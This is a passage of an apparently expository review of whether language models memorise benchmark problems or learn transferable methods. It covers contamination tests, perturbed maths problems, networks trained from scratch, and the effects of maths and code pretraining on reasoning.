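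The evidence that the gains don't carry over is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before training, and guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may be too hard for it to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge, the related benchmark for ZebraLogic, has science questions instead of logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge both problems and describe the flat scores as only weak evidence against transfer. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

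MBPP doesn't fit the pattern. Training on new Python solutions raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, by 11.7 points, more than the gain on the unseen half of MBPP. Each new solution took a different approach from the original and had an explanatory comment above every line. Training on exact copies of the originals raised the score on the seen half by 16.6 points but barely changed the score on the unseen half, and the HumanEval score fell. This may be because varied, explained solutions teach more about programming than copies do. The HumanEval gain is a little over twice its standard error, so the experiment needs repeating.

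The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the texts most similar to the mysteries, excluding duplicates. Its MuSR score stayed between 65% and 69%, which suggests that a similar topic isn't enough. But the score also depended on which model wrote the solutions to the mysteries. It reached only 81 to 83% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The similar texts seem to have kept their original answers. If so, the comparison between them and the mysteries changed both the problems and the source of the answers.

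### Duplicates at a realistic rate

The fine-tuning text in these experiments consisted entirely of duplicates. For a more realistic test, the team estimated from its search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied this rate to MuSR. It trained one copy of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries.

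After ten passes, the copies that trained on duplicates did better on the unseen mysteries:

| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain. The duplicates had made no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the copy without duplicates got worse.

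The duplication rate is also realistic only for each mystery taken individually, since the duplicates together made up 5% of the training text. For the unseen mysteries, that total may matter more than the number per mystery. The search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so their natural rate there may be close to zero.

The team also tried exact copies at the same rate. Qwen3.5-9B then solved 100% of the mysteries in the half of the benchmark it had trained on and 75.0% of those in the unseen half. Its score on the unseen half was 11.7 points higher than that of the version trained only on ordinary examples, so besides memorising the half it trained on, it had learned something that helped with unseen mysteries.

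### Memorising and learning at the same time

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied this combination with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Everyone in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Mia says "Tom is a knave" and Tom says "Mia and I are the same." If Mia were lying, Tom would be a knight and his statement would be true. Mia would then be a knight too, which contradicts her lying. Mia is therefore a knight and Tom a knave. If Tom says "different" instead of "the same", the answer is reversed, and a model that has memorised the original answer will get the new puzzle wrong.

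The researchers measured memorisation by changing puzzles in this way:

$$\text{memorisation score}=\frac{\text{puzzles solved}-\text{puzzles still solved after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

"On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning" fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people, in some runs using only the answers. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. But accuracy on new puzzles rose during the same training, and training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes.

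A model's memorisation score can rise even as a smaller share of the puzzles it solves fail after a change. In an invented example, a model early in training solves 30 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 6 of those after they are changed, for a score of 0.24. Later it solves 95, and still solves 43 of those after the change, for a score of 0.52. The number of puzzles it solves only in their original form has risen from 24 to 52, but the number it solves in both forms has risen from 6 to 43. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama-3-8B over the course of training.

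Training GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles without worked steps raised its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles from almost 0 to 52%. A random guess would be right one time in 256. There are about 10²⁴ puzzles of this size, so the model can't have memorised the test. Training on worked steps generally gave better results.

The fine-tuned models' skill was narrow in some respects. They got almost every puzzle wrong when the researchers redefined knights as liars. All the gains were on puzzles from one generator, so they are evidence of near transfer, like the gains on unseen MuSR mysteries.

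More passes through the data can increase memorisation with little change in accuracy. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. The model solved 75.6% of GSM8K's test problems after three passes and 76.4% after ten. But its *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss) on the official test solutions was about 4.5 times as high after ten passes as after three, so the loss had risen by ln 4.5, or about 1.5 nats per token. They call this *over-memorisation*. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar divergence between loss and single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K in 2021.

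This is probably because a problem with one right answer can have many correct solutions. The over-trained model gives a high probability to its own way of writing a solution and a low probability to the official wording, but still reaches the right number.

Extra passes over the training text did some harm, though only a little in these tests. Adding a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" lowered the model's average accuracy by 1.5 points after three passes and by 4 points after ten. On six other tests of mathematics and science, the average fell from 60.2 after three passes to 58.1 after ten. Much of that drop comes from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test with four options, where the score fell from 17.9 to 12.0. Guessing would give 25, so unreadable answers probably lowered both scores. Without this test, the average fell by 1.2 points.

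A model may therefore have memorised some problems and still have the skill to solve them, so good results on new problems don't rule out memorisation.

### Tests on recent models

Repeating GSM1k on today's leading models would reveal little, because the best reported scores on GSM8K were already over 95% in June 2024. *GIM* (2026) made a similar comparison using tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. It estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on public and private problems. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no configuration did noticeably better on the public problems. This is good evidence against memorisation of test items, but training on similar tasks would raise both estimates, just as it raised scores on both halves of MuSR.

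The result was similar for university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared problems with and without solutions online. Across five models, scores on a 0-to-1 scale averaged only 0.017 higher when a solution was online. The largest gap for any one model was 0.067, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that model, so the comparison could easily miss an advantage of several hundredths.

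Other tests suggest that models do retain parts of public benchmarks. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess a hidden answer option in multiple-choice questions, mostly about finance and machine learning. They succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated questions. This doesn't prove memorisation, because the models may have been able to infer some options from the others.

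The evidence is more direct for open models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination test to four small models and flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model. The test flagged none when the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators in the same problems, although that change would make the text unfamiliar to any model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models can reproduce complete test questions and answers that weren't in the prompt. Researchers who start a comparison from such a base model can't assume the benchmark is new to it.

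Giving no credit for the leaked problems lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This correction may be too harsh, because a model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them, or too mild, because training on leaked problems can also raise the score on the rest of the benchmark.

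## Whether the skill survives changes to the problem

Olmo 3 may have improved on the unseen half of MuSR because it learned a general skill, or because it learned a procedure that works only on mysteries generated by one program. Researchers test which kind of learning a model has done by changing the numbers in a problem or the method needed to solve it.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

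The best-known test with new numbers is GSM-Symbolic. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. The 25 models they tested were consistently less accurate on the 5,000 variants than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and dispute this conclusion. The comparison depends on only 100 original problems. If a model solves each of them with a probability of 80%, its score has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be luck. The 50 variants of a problem also tend to be hard or easy together, so they can't count as 50 independent problems. The re-analysis therefore gives each template its own difficulty,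 *u*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{variant}+u_{\text{template}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. A negative β means new versions are harder than originals of the same template. The difference was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measure this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem. A problem that mentions 4 and 16 scores 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, and changing the 16 to 160 raises the score to 2.8. After adjusting for this difference, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python function instead of a written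 calculation. One of the other three models is Phi-2, which had also lost 6 points on GSM1k.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. But the original data only weakly support a general claim about reasoning.

Changing the numbers in a problem barely affects newer models' accuracy. In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in geometry problems from Chinese high-school entrance exams. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the change for four models from 2025.

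| Model | 1–4 steps, before | After | 5–8 steps, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (thinking) | 89.7 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 79.8 |
| o3 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.2 | 95.2 | 84.5 | 86.8 |

The average change is −0.7 points. These models gave the original problem's answer to the altered problem at most 1.3% of the time, so they rarely repeat memorised answers to such problems.

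Irrelevant sentences lower accuracy more, especially in small models. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, took sentences with numbers from some GSM8K problems and inserted them into others. One such sentence lowered the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 97.4% to 95.7%. When the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, o3 solved 93.9% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 94.1% to 84.5% with one sentence and to 67.3% at the highest ratio. Irrelevant sentences without numbers had much less effect. A model would behave like this if it had learned to use every number in a problem, which usually works on GSM8K because its problems seldom contain unneeded numbers.

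Sun and colleagues also deleted the question from the end of each problem, and the models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of memorisation. But in their example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Most readers could guess that the missing question is about his profit.

### When the old method stops working

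In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted to change problems so that a fixed method would fail. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset and wrote two altered versions of each. The *simple* version has a different answer but can still be solved by the original method. The *hard* version differs from the original problem by only a few words, but the original method no longer solves it.

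In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 1/12. Seating twelve people instead of ten would be a simple change, because the same method gives 12/220, or 3/55.

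In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the question is how likely it is that the second presenter sat directly between the first and the third. The three must still be neighbours, and the person in the middle presents second in one case out of three, so the answer is 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, worked out that the three had to be neighbours and then answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of the ten mistakes were of this kind. Huang and colleagues call this a form of memorisation, in which a model applies a familiar technique without checking that it fits. However, a careless student could make the same mistake, and most of the original solution is still useful here, since the solver only has to multiply 1/12 by 1/3.

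Some of the 279 problems come from MATH's training set and the rest from its test set. The table gives accuracy for each set.

| Model | Original, training part | Original, test part | Simple, training part | Simple, test part | Hard, training part | Hard, test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3 | 27.0 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 16.5 | 12.2 |
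| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2 | 33.0 | 44.5 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 97.4 | 79.3 | 77.4 |

MetaMath-13B is the clearest case of overfitting. Its developers fine-tuned it on reworked versions of the training problems in GSM8K and MATH. It solved 53 of the 164 original problems from the training part but only 12 of their simple versions, and only 6 of the 115 originals from the test part. The test problems aren't harder in general, since o1-mini did equally well on both parts. MetaMath had evidently learned to answer particular problems, and it could no longer solve most of them when the numbers changed.

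Mathstral also did better on the training part, by 16 points, but it kept 14 points of this advantage on the simple versions. If the advantage comes from training on these problems, the model learned how to solve them even with different numbers. On the hard versions, the advantage was only 4 points, which is within the sampling error. NuminaMath's scores show a similar pattern. We would expect these results if training on a problem teaches the method for that problem and little else. But both models did so badly on the hard versions that a larger benefit would be difficult to detect.

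o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple versions and 78% on the hard ones. Remembered training problems can't explain the drop, because it was no larger on the training part than on the test part. A habit of reusing familiar methods could explain it, but the hard versions are also harder. The PhD students often raised the degree of a polynomial, for example, or made a number too large for trying every case.

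o1-mini failed the hard version of 56 problems after solving the original or the simple version. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its errors and attributed 40% of them to memorisation, in their broad sense of the term. If that share holds for all 56 problems, memorisation accounts for about 22 of them, or roughly 8 points of the 16-point drop. With only 20 errors, the share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so memorisation could account for anywhere from 4 to 12 points of the drop. Difficulty probably explains much of the rest.

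The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58% to 83% on the simple versions and from 39% to 49% on the hard ones. The old solution therefore helped even on the hard versions, where the old method fails, though it helped less. For o1-mini, 24 hard problems went from wrong to right and another 24 from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues think the old solution misled the model on the second 24. Some of the changes must be due to chance, since o1-mini doesn't always give the same answer to the same problem.

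### New rules of arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the problem more drastically, by altering the rules of arithmetic in nine different ways. One version adds 5 to every result, so 123 + 10 = 138, and another reverses the sign of every result. The model has to infer the rule from a few solved examples in the prompt. Ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions.

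GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in August 2025, got 73% right after eight examples and 87% after 512. Smaller models often returned to ordinary arithmetic. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 35% with 64 examples, while the version specialised in mathematics stayed at 20%, about what it would score by ignoring the examples. The two versions' training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that mathematical text caused the lower score.

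O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 sets of examples for each rule. Accuracy on the training sets rose by up to 61 points. On new sets with the same rules, the gains were mostly much smaller, and accuracy fell by 21 points on the rule that swaps two digits. But accuracy rose by 55 points on the rule that changes the sign of the result, and it still rose by 31 points on that rule when the researchers trained the model on only the other eight.

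A lack of variety in the training text may explain part of this failure. One random seed generated all the training sets and also determined details such as which digits change places. Changing the sign involves no such details. But accuracy on the digit swap also fell, by 25.5 points, when the model trained only on the eight other rules, so the model can't simply have learned to swap the wrong digits.

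### Models trained from scratch

Researchers can rule out help from similar problems in the pretraining text by training a small network only on text they generated themselves. Two well-known experiments did this and led to opposite conclusions.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as one classroom having three times as many backpacks as two others combined. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 on problems that needed at most 15 operations, or at most 21 in a harder version. The networks remained accurate on problems that needed more operations than any in the training text. They also tended to write the shortest solution, leaving out quantities that the question didn't require. The generator can produce billions of solution templates, so the networks can't have memorised them all.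 The researchers conclude that the networks learned a reasoning skill.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to transform short strings of letters. One operation shifted each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ, and another moved the letters around within the string. The networks wrote out the intermediate steps and did almost perfectly on strings like those in training. They failed on new combinations of operations and on strings of a different length, often writing plausible steps but giving the wrong answer. A little fine-tuning on the new type of problem restored accuracy. The researchers interpret this as extending the range of problems familiar to the networks, not as teaching them a general skill.

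The difference in training text can explain much of the disagreement, because training favours a general rule more strongly when the text contains exceptions to the narrower ones. If every string in training has four letters, "change the first four letters" and "change every letter" predict the text equally well, and a network that learned the narrower rule will fail on five letters. In Ye's text, problems vary in length and structure, so a rule that worked for only one length would raise the loss on all the others.

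The tests also differ in how far they depart from the training problems. Ye's longer problems use the same operations and vocabulary as the training problems. Some of Zhao's test problems combine operations in ways the network has never seen, and a network with no other experience has little basis for guessing what those combinations require. Architecture also matters. Ye's networks encode the distance between tokens, which makes longer text easier to handle than if each position had its own learned code.

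Each experiment therefore shows only what next-token prediction does with one kind of text. A large language model is trained on text about problems of many lengths and types, which makes it more like Ye's networks. But for a rare method, its training text may contain only a handful of similar examples, as it did for Zhao's networks.

Large models do get worse on longer problems, but errors accumulating over more steps could account for most of the decline. In GeoLaux, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer to 95.3% of problems with one to four steps and 71.3% of those with 13 to 24. If the long problems have five times as many steps and the risk of error is the same at each, accuracy should drop to 0.953⁵, or 79%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the same calculation gives a drop from 94.5% to 75%, but the model scored 81.1%.

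*OMEGA* (2025) separates three kinds of change that other tests tend to mix. Exploratory problems use a familiar method but are harder, compositional problems combine skills that the model practised separately, and transformative problems need an unfamiliar approach. Training Qwen models with reinforcement learning produced clear gains on exploratory problems, limited gains on compositional ones and almost none on transformative ones. Reinforcement learning, like next-token prediction, thus has trouble producing new methods.

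### The same method or the same topic

If training on worked solutions teaches methods, a model should benefit from solutions that use the right method even when they are about another topic. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) tested this with two topics, probability and combinatorics, and two methods.

One method is to find an *invariant*, a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 10 are on a board, and a player keeps replacing two of them with their sum. The last number will be 55 whatever the player does, because the total never changes. The other method is *double counting*. If each of 12 club members sits on three committees, and each committee has four members, there are 36 memberships. Counting them by committee gives four times the number of committees, so there are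 nine committees.

The topics and methods form four groups of problems. When the test consists of probability problems with an invariant, the design looks like this:

| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | test problems | training text with the same method |
| Double counting | training text with the same topic | not used |

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the text that shared the test problems' method and another on the text that shared their topic, then compared the two copies' scores on those problems. They repeated this with each of the four groups as the test.

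This rotation prevents better solutions in one group from biasing the average result. Suppose one group's solutions are so clear that training on them raises the score on any test by 4 points. That group serves once as the text with the same method, which adds 4 points to the difference, and once as the text with the same topic, which subtracts 4, so the two effects cancel in the average. The rotation can't remove effects that depend on a particular pairing of training text and test.

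Across five base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, training on the same method beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 points. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with number theory and geometry as the topics. The methods were the pigeonhole principle (13 people can't all have been born in different months) and counting the complement (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total). The average advantage was 14.3 points. Training on the same method did better in all 40 combinations of model and test.

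The gain was often large relative to the starting score. On combinatorics problems with an invariant, Llama-3-8B went from 0.8% to 25.7% after training on probability problems with an invariant, but only to 6.4% after training on combinatorics problems that used double counting. Formatting may explain much of the low starting score, but both trained copies of the model learned from solutions from the same source, so better formatting alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. In the first experiment, training Qwen3-4B on the same topic lowered its accuracy by an average of 6.3 points.

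Language models wrote all the problems and solutions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote each problem for a given topic and method, then solved it eight more times without being told which method to use. Three other models had to agree on the method in these solutions. Two models also checked the final answers, and the researchers replaced 83 of the first 2,000 problems because the answers disagreed. They reviewed 50 problems by hand and found no errors.

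This process ensures that the method is the natural one for each problem, but it may also make the problems too uniform. A model that writes hundreds of pigeonhole problems may keep using the same few formulas and phrases, whatever the topic. The second experiment gives some reason for concern, because the advantage averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole problems but less than 4 on complement problems. Repeated wording could explain this gap, but so could a difference in quality between the two sets of solutions, although the effect of that difference would cancel in the overall average. The researchers checked that problems with the same topic resemble each other more closely than problems with the same method do, but they did not compare the solutions. Repeating the experiment with problems written by many people would better test whether the models learned the method or its usual wording.

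With this reservation, the experiment strongly supports the view that text teaches reusable procedures, at least within mathematics. It is also hard to reconcile with a version of the substitutes view in which models match only the surface of a problem, because the more similar problems helped less.

The content of the solutions matters as well as the choice of problems. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a worked solution applies a theorem without explaining when the theorem holds. They found that models tended to apply Pythagoras' theorem to triangles without a right angle if the words "right angle" appeared in the question. So they rewrote the MATH training problems as descriptions of theorems, with the conditions for using each one, counterexamples, and instructions for matching its terms to the objects in a problem. Longer texts showed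 how to combine theorems.

Training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning in both cases. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on the usual problems and solutions lowered its accuracy on 500 MATH test problems from 30.6% to 23.4%, while fine-tuning on the theorem texts raised it to 39.4%. On GSM1k, the usual solutions lowered its score from 56.3% to 39.0%, and the theorem texts left it almost unchanged at 57.2%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose with both kinds of text, by 4 points with the solutions and 14 with the theorems.

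Peng and colleagues say the two kinds of text draw on the same knowledge, but the counterexamples and conditions add information missing from the solutions. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so training on short textbook solutions may have replaced a better way of writing out their reasoning. The comparison still shows that the same objective can lower or raise accuracy on unseen problems, depending on how the text presents the mathematics.

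### Research mathematics

The strongest AI systems of 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems, including nearly all the hardest ones in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of these problems are unpublished, so the systems probably didn't copy the solutions. This is good evidence that systems built on language models can go well beyond the problems in their training text. But it can't show how much next-token prediction contributes, because developers follow it with extensive reinforcement learning and let the systems reason at length, often with access to code.

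## Whether pretraining on domain text helps outside the domain

Goudarzi and colleagues found that a model can learn a method from solutions to problems on another topic, but all their topics were mathematical. Many researchers hope that training on mathematics will also improve a model's reasoning in general. Continued pretraining seems a good way to achieve this because it uses billions of tokens of varied text instead of a few thousand similar solutions.

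### Five ways to train on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested five kinds of training: continued pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on science and engineering questions, fine-tuning on short solutions, fine-tuning on long solutions, and reinforcement learning. They compared each model with a version without the mathematical training. They report that continued pretraining improved scores on six of eight tests of general reasoning, while fine-tuning on short solutions mostly lowered them.

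The table shows the changes in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. Mistral-7B is the baseline for every model except DeepSeekMath. DeepSeekMath, which started from the programming model DeepSeek-Coder, improved on six of the eight tests. Rho-Math, the other model with continued pretraining, started from Mistral-7B and improved on only four. MAmmoTH2 was trained on about 10 million questions and answers from mathematics, science and engineering.

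| Test | DeepSeekMath | Rho-Math | MAmmoTH2 | Short solutions in words | Short solutions in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | +0.4 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| LogiQA (logic in words) | +1.0 | +0.2 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| ProofWriter (deduction from rules) | −2.6 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.1 | −4.7 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-STEM (science, without mathematics problems) | +6.8 | +0.3 | +2.7 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
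| WinoGrande (common sense) | −1.0 | −4.8 | −5.5 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +6.0 | −4.1 | +2.4 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| BBH (mixed multi-step tasks) | +3.8 | +1.7 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Mean | +2.1 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

Among the models that started from Mistral-7B, continued pretraining had no advantage. Rho-Math's scores fell on average about as much as those of the model fine-tuned on short solutions in words. Zhou's group writes that the two short-solution models got worse on seven and eight tests respectively, but by its own scores each got worse on six.

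DeepSeekMath's gains on six of eight tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. On the four-option tests GPQA and LogiQA, both DeepSeekMath and its baseline scored between 23% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On ZebraLogic, both scored around 5%. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of the eight would rise about 14% of the time.

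The gains that matter are on MMLU-STEM, ARC-Challenge and BBH. The first two benchmarks consist of science questions, so the model may have done better on them because its training text contained relevant facts. The BBH gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, though it is under four points.

### What else was in the training

DeepSeekMath trained on ordinary code and general text as well as mathematics. According to *DeepSeekMath*, its 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining were 56% mathematical web pages, 10% research papers, 4% mathematical code, 20% ordinary code from GitHub and 10% general web text. The baseline received none of the 150 billion tokens of ordinary code and general text. The general text alone could have helped a model that had specialised in programming. The missing control is a copy of DeepSeek-Coder trained for just as long, with other text in place of the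 mathematics.

Rho-Math also differs in its data and its loss. It was trained on OpenWebMath, which has 13.6 billion tokens, and its loss counted only tokens selected for their value in learning mathematics. The tokens excluded from the loss may have helped preserve other abilities, so ordinary next-token training on the same pages might have produced a different result. Mistral-7B was also a general model with a higher WinoGrande score than DeepSeek-Coder, so it had more general ability to lose.

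After continued pretraining, Zhou's group fine-tuned both models and their baselines on about 200,000 general conversations. This makes the comparison fairer, because all the models learned to follow instructions from the same text. But the scores therefore measure the combined effect of both stages of training. Fine-tuning may have repaired some damage from the mathematical text or removed some of its benefits.

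Zhou and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining transfers better because its text covers more subjects. When they plotted embeddings of training texts and test questions, OpenWebMath overlapped with the general reasoning tests more than a set of short mathematics solutions did. But Rho-Math, which was trained on OpenWebMath, did no better than the model trained on the short solutions, so overlap alone can't explain the better transfer.

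Even within mathematics, a gain in one language may not carry over to another. DeepSeekMath compared training collections on a small model, and its tests included Chinese school mathematics. The original model scored 12.3% on that test. Training on OpenWebMath, which is mainly English, raised the score to 16.8%, and training on MathPile, which is mostly research papers, lowered it to 1.2%. The paper's own collection, which includes Chinese pages, raised it to 41.5%.

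### What 817 solutions can change

LIMO, a model fine-tuned on 817 long mathematics solutions, gained more outside mathematics than either model with continued pretraining. It started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much stronger model that already followed instructions well. Zhou and colleagues tested it on six tasks outside mathematics, and its score rose on all six. It rose from 26.4 to 44.5 on ZebraLogic, from 65.4 to 73.1 on LogiQA, and from 69.3 to 77.5 on CRUX, which tests whether a model can predict the inputs or outputs of short programs.

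The solutions include checks and corrections, and LIMO also began to write longer reasoning on other subjects. Its average answer on LogiQA grew from 414 to 2,303 tokens. In one example it corrected its own mistakes and reached the right answer, while the original model followed a single line of reasoning to a wrong answer.

The form of the solutions matters. A related model, s1.1, started from the same model and was trained on 1,000 long solutions, mostly mathematical. Zhou's group had GPT-4o shorten these solutions to about 419 tokens each and trained another copy of the starting model on the result. Across the six tasks, training on the long solutions raised the average score by 4.8 points, while training on the short ones lowered it by 6.6. The questions were the same, so mathematical content alone can't explain the gain. But GPT-4o's rewriting changed the writing style as well as the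 length, and one score, on GPQA, still rose with the short solutions.

With so few examples, fine-tuning most likely elicited checking and backtracking in subjects where the model already had the necessary knowledge. Researchers could test how much of the gain comes from length alone by making the original model write equally long answers without fine-tuning it.

The fifth method, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, also improved scores outside mathematics. The Qwen2.5-32B base model went from 54.8 to 63.9 on LogiQA and from 79.7 to 92.2 on ARC-Challenge. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scored slightly higher, at 65.4 and 93.3, so much of the improvement may come from better answer formatting and instruction following.

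### Code with and without explanations

Developers often credit program code with improving a model's reasoning. DeepSeekMath was trained from a code model because its developers found that training on code first made later mathematical training more effective. Ma and others reported that mixing code with text in pretraining improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning. Aryabumi and others got their best overall results when code made up about a quarter of the training data.

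The meaning of "code" varies between these experiments. Aryabumi's group included web pages and documents written in markup languages, which contain a lot of ordinary prose. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates *pure code*, meaning functions and scripts with their comments removed, from text that mixes code with explanations, such as a financial calculation that alternates between Python and prose.

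They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and pretrained models on the full corpus, on a version without pure code, and on a version without mathematics. When they removed one kind of text, they added more of the others to keep the number of training tokens the same. The models probably saw only a small part of the corpus. The training details list 24,000 updates of 2,048 sequences each, so a single pass through the corpus would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens.

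In the main experiment, the model trained with pure code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the model trained without it. The gap was 22.6% on the MATH competition problems and 47.2% on the harder OlympiadBench problems. Zhao and colleagues say that four smaller models follow the same pattern, but those models' detailed scores only partly support this.

The table shows how many points each of these models gained or lost when its training text included pure code or mathematics. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. The other two are ordinary dense models with 5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

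| Text included | Test | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5B | Dense, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure code | MATH-500 | −7.2 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −2.8 |
| Pure code | OlympiadBench | +0.9 | +3.4 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| Mathematics | CruxEval (inputs and outputs of programs) | +3.7 | +4.8 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Mathematics | ARC-Challenge | −2.7 | −3.7 | −1.7 | −5.8 |

Training on pure code lowered the MATH score in every case but raised the OlympiadBench score, contrary to the main result. Training on mathematics helped all four models work out what programs do, although the main experiment showed a loss of 17.3% on the same test. In several places in the detailed results, different models also have identical averages, so some of the figures must be copying errors. The claim that pure code harms mathematical reasoning in general is therefore uncertain.

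The ARC-Challenge results are more consistent. All four models did worse on school science questions when mathematics took up part of their training, whereas DeepSeekMath had gained six points on the same test. However, DeepSeekMath received extra training, while Zhao's models received mathematics in place of other text. Mathematics may be better for science questions than no further training but worse than the web pages, books and encyclopedia articles it replaces. The same distinction may explain why code looks helpful as an earlier stage of training and harmful when it takes up part of a fixed amount of training.

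Zhao's group attributes the benefits that others found to text mixing code with explanations. But the group never trained a model without this mixed text, so the experiment doesn't measure the text's effect. *MathCoder2* (2024) gives the idea some direct support. In continued pretraining, pairing written reasoning steps with the corresponding code worked better than using either alone, though the tests were mathematical.

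In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to find mathematical documents laid out like code, with explicit steps and indentation. Replacing part of the mathematics with these documents raised the average mathematics score by 17.6% in relative terms and lowered programming scores by only about 1%. Scores on GSM8K, a set of easy word problems, fell by 6.3%. The selected texts were also about five times as long as those in the MATH dataset. They may have helped because they explained more, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of their layout.

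### Adding worked solutions during pretraining

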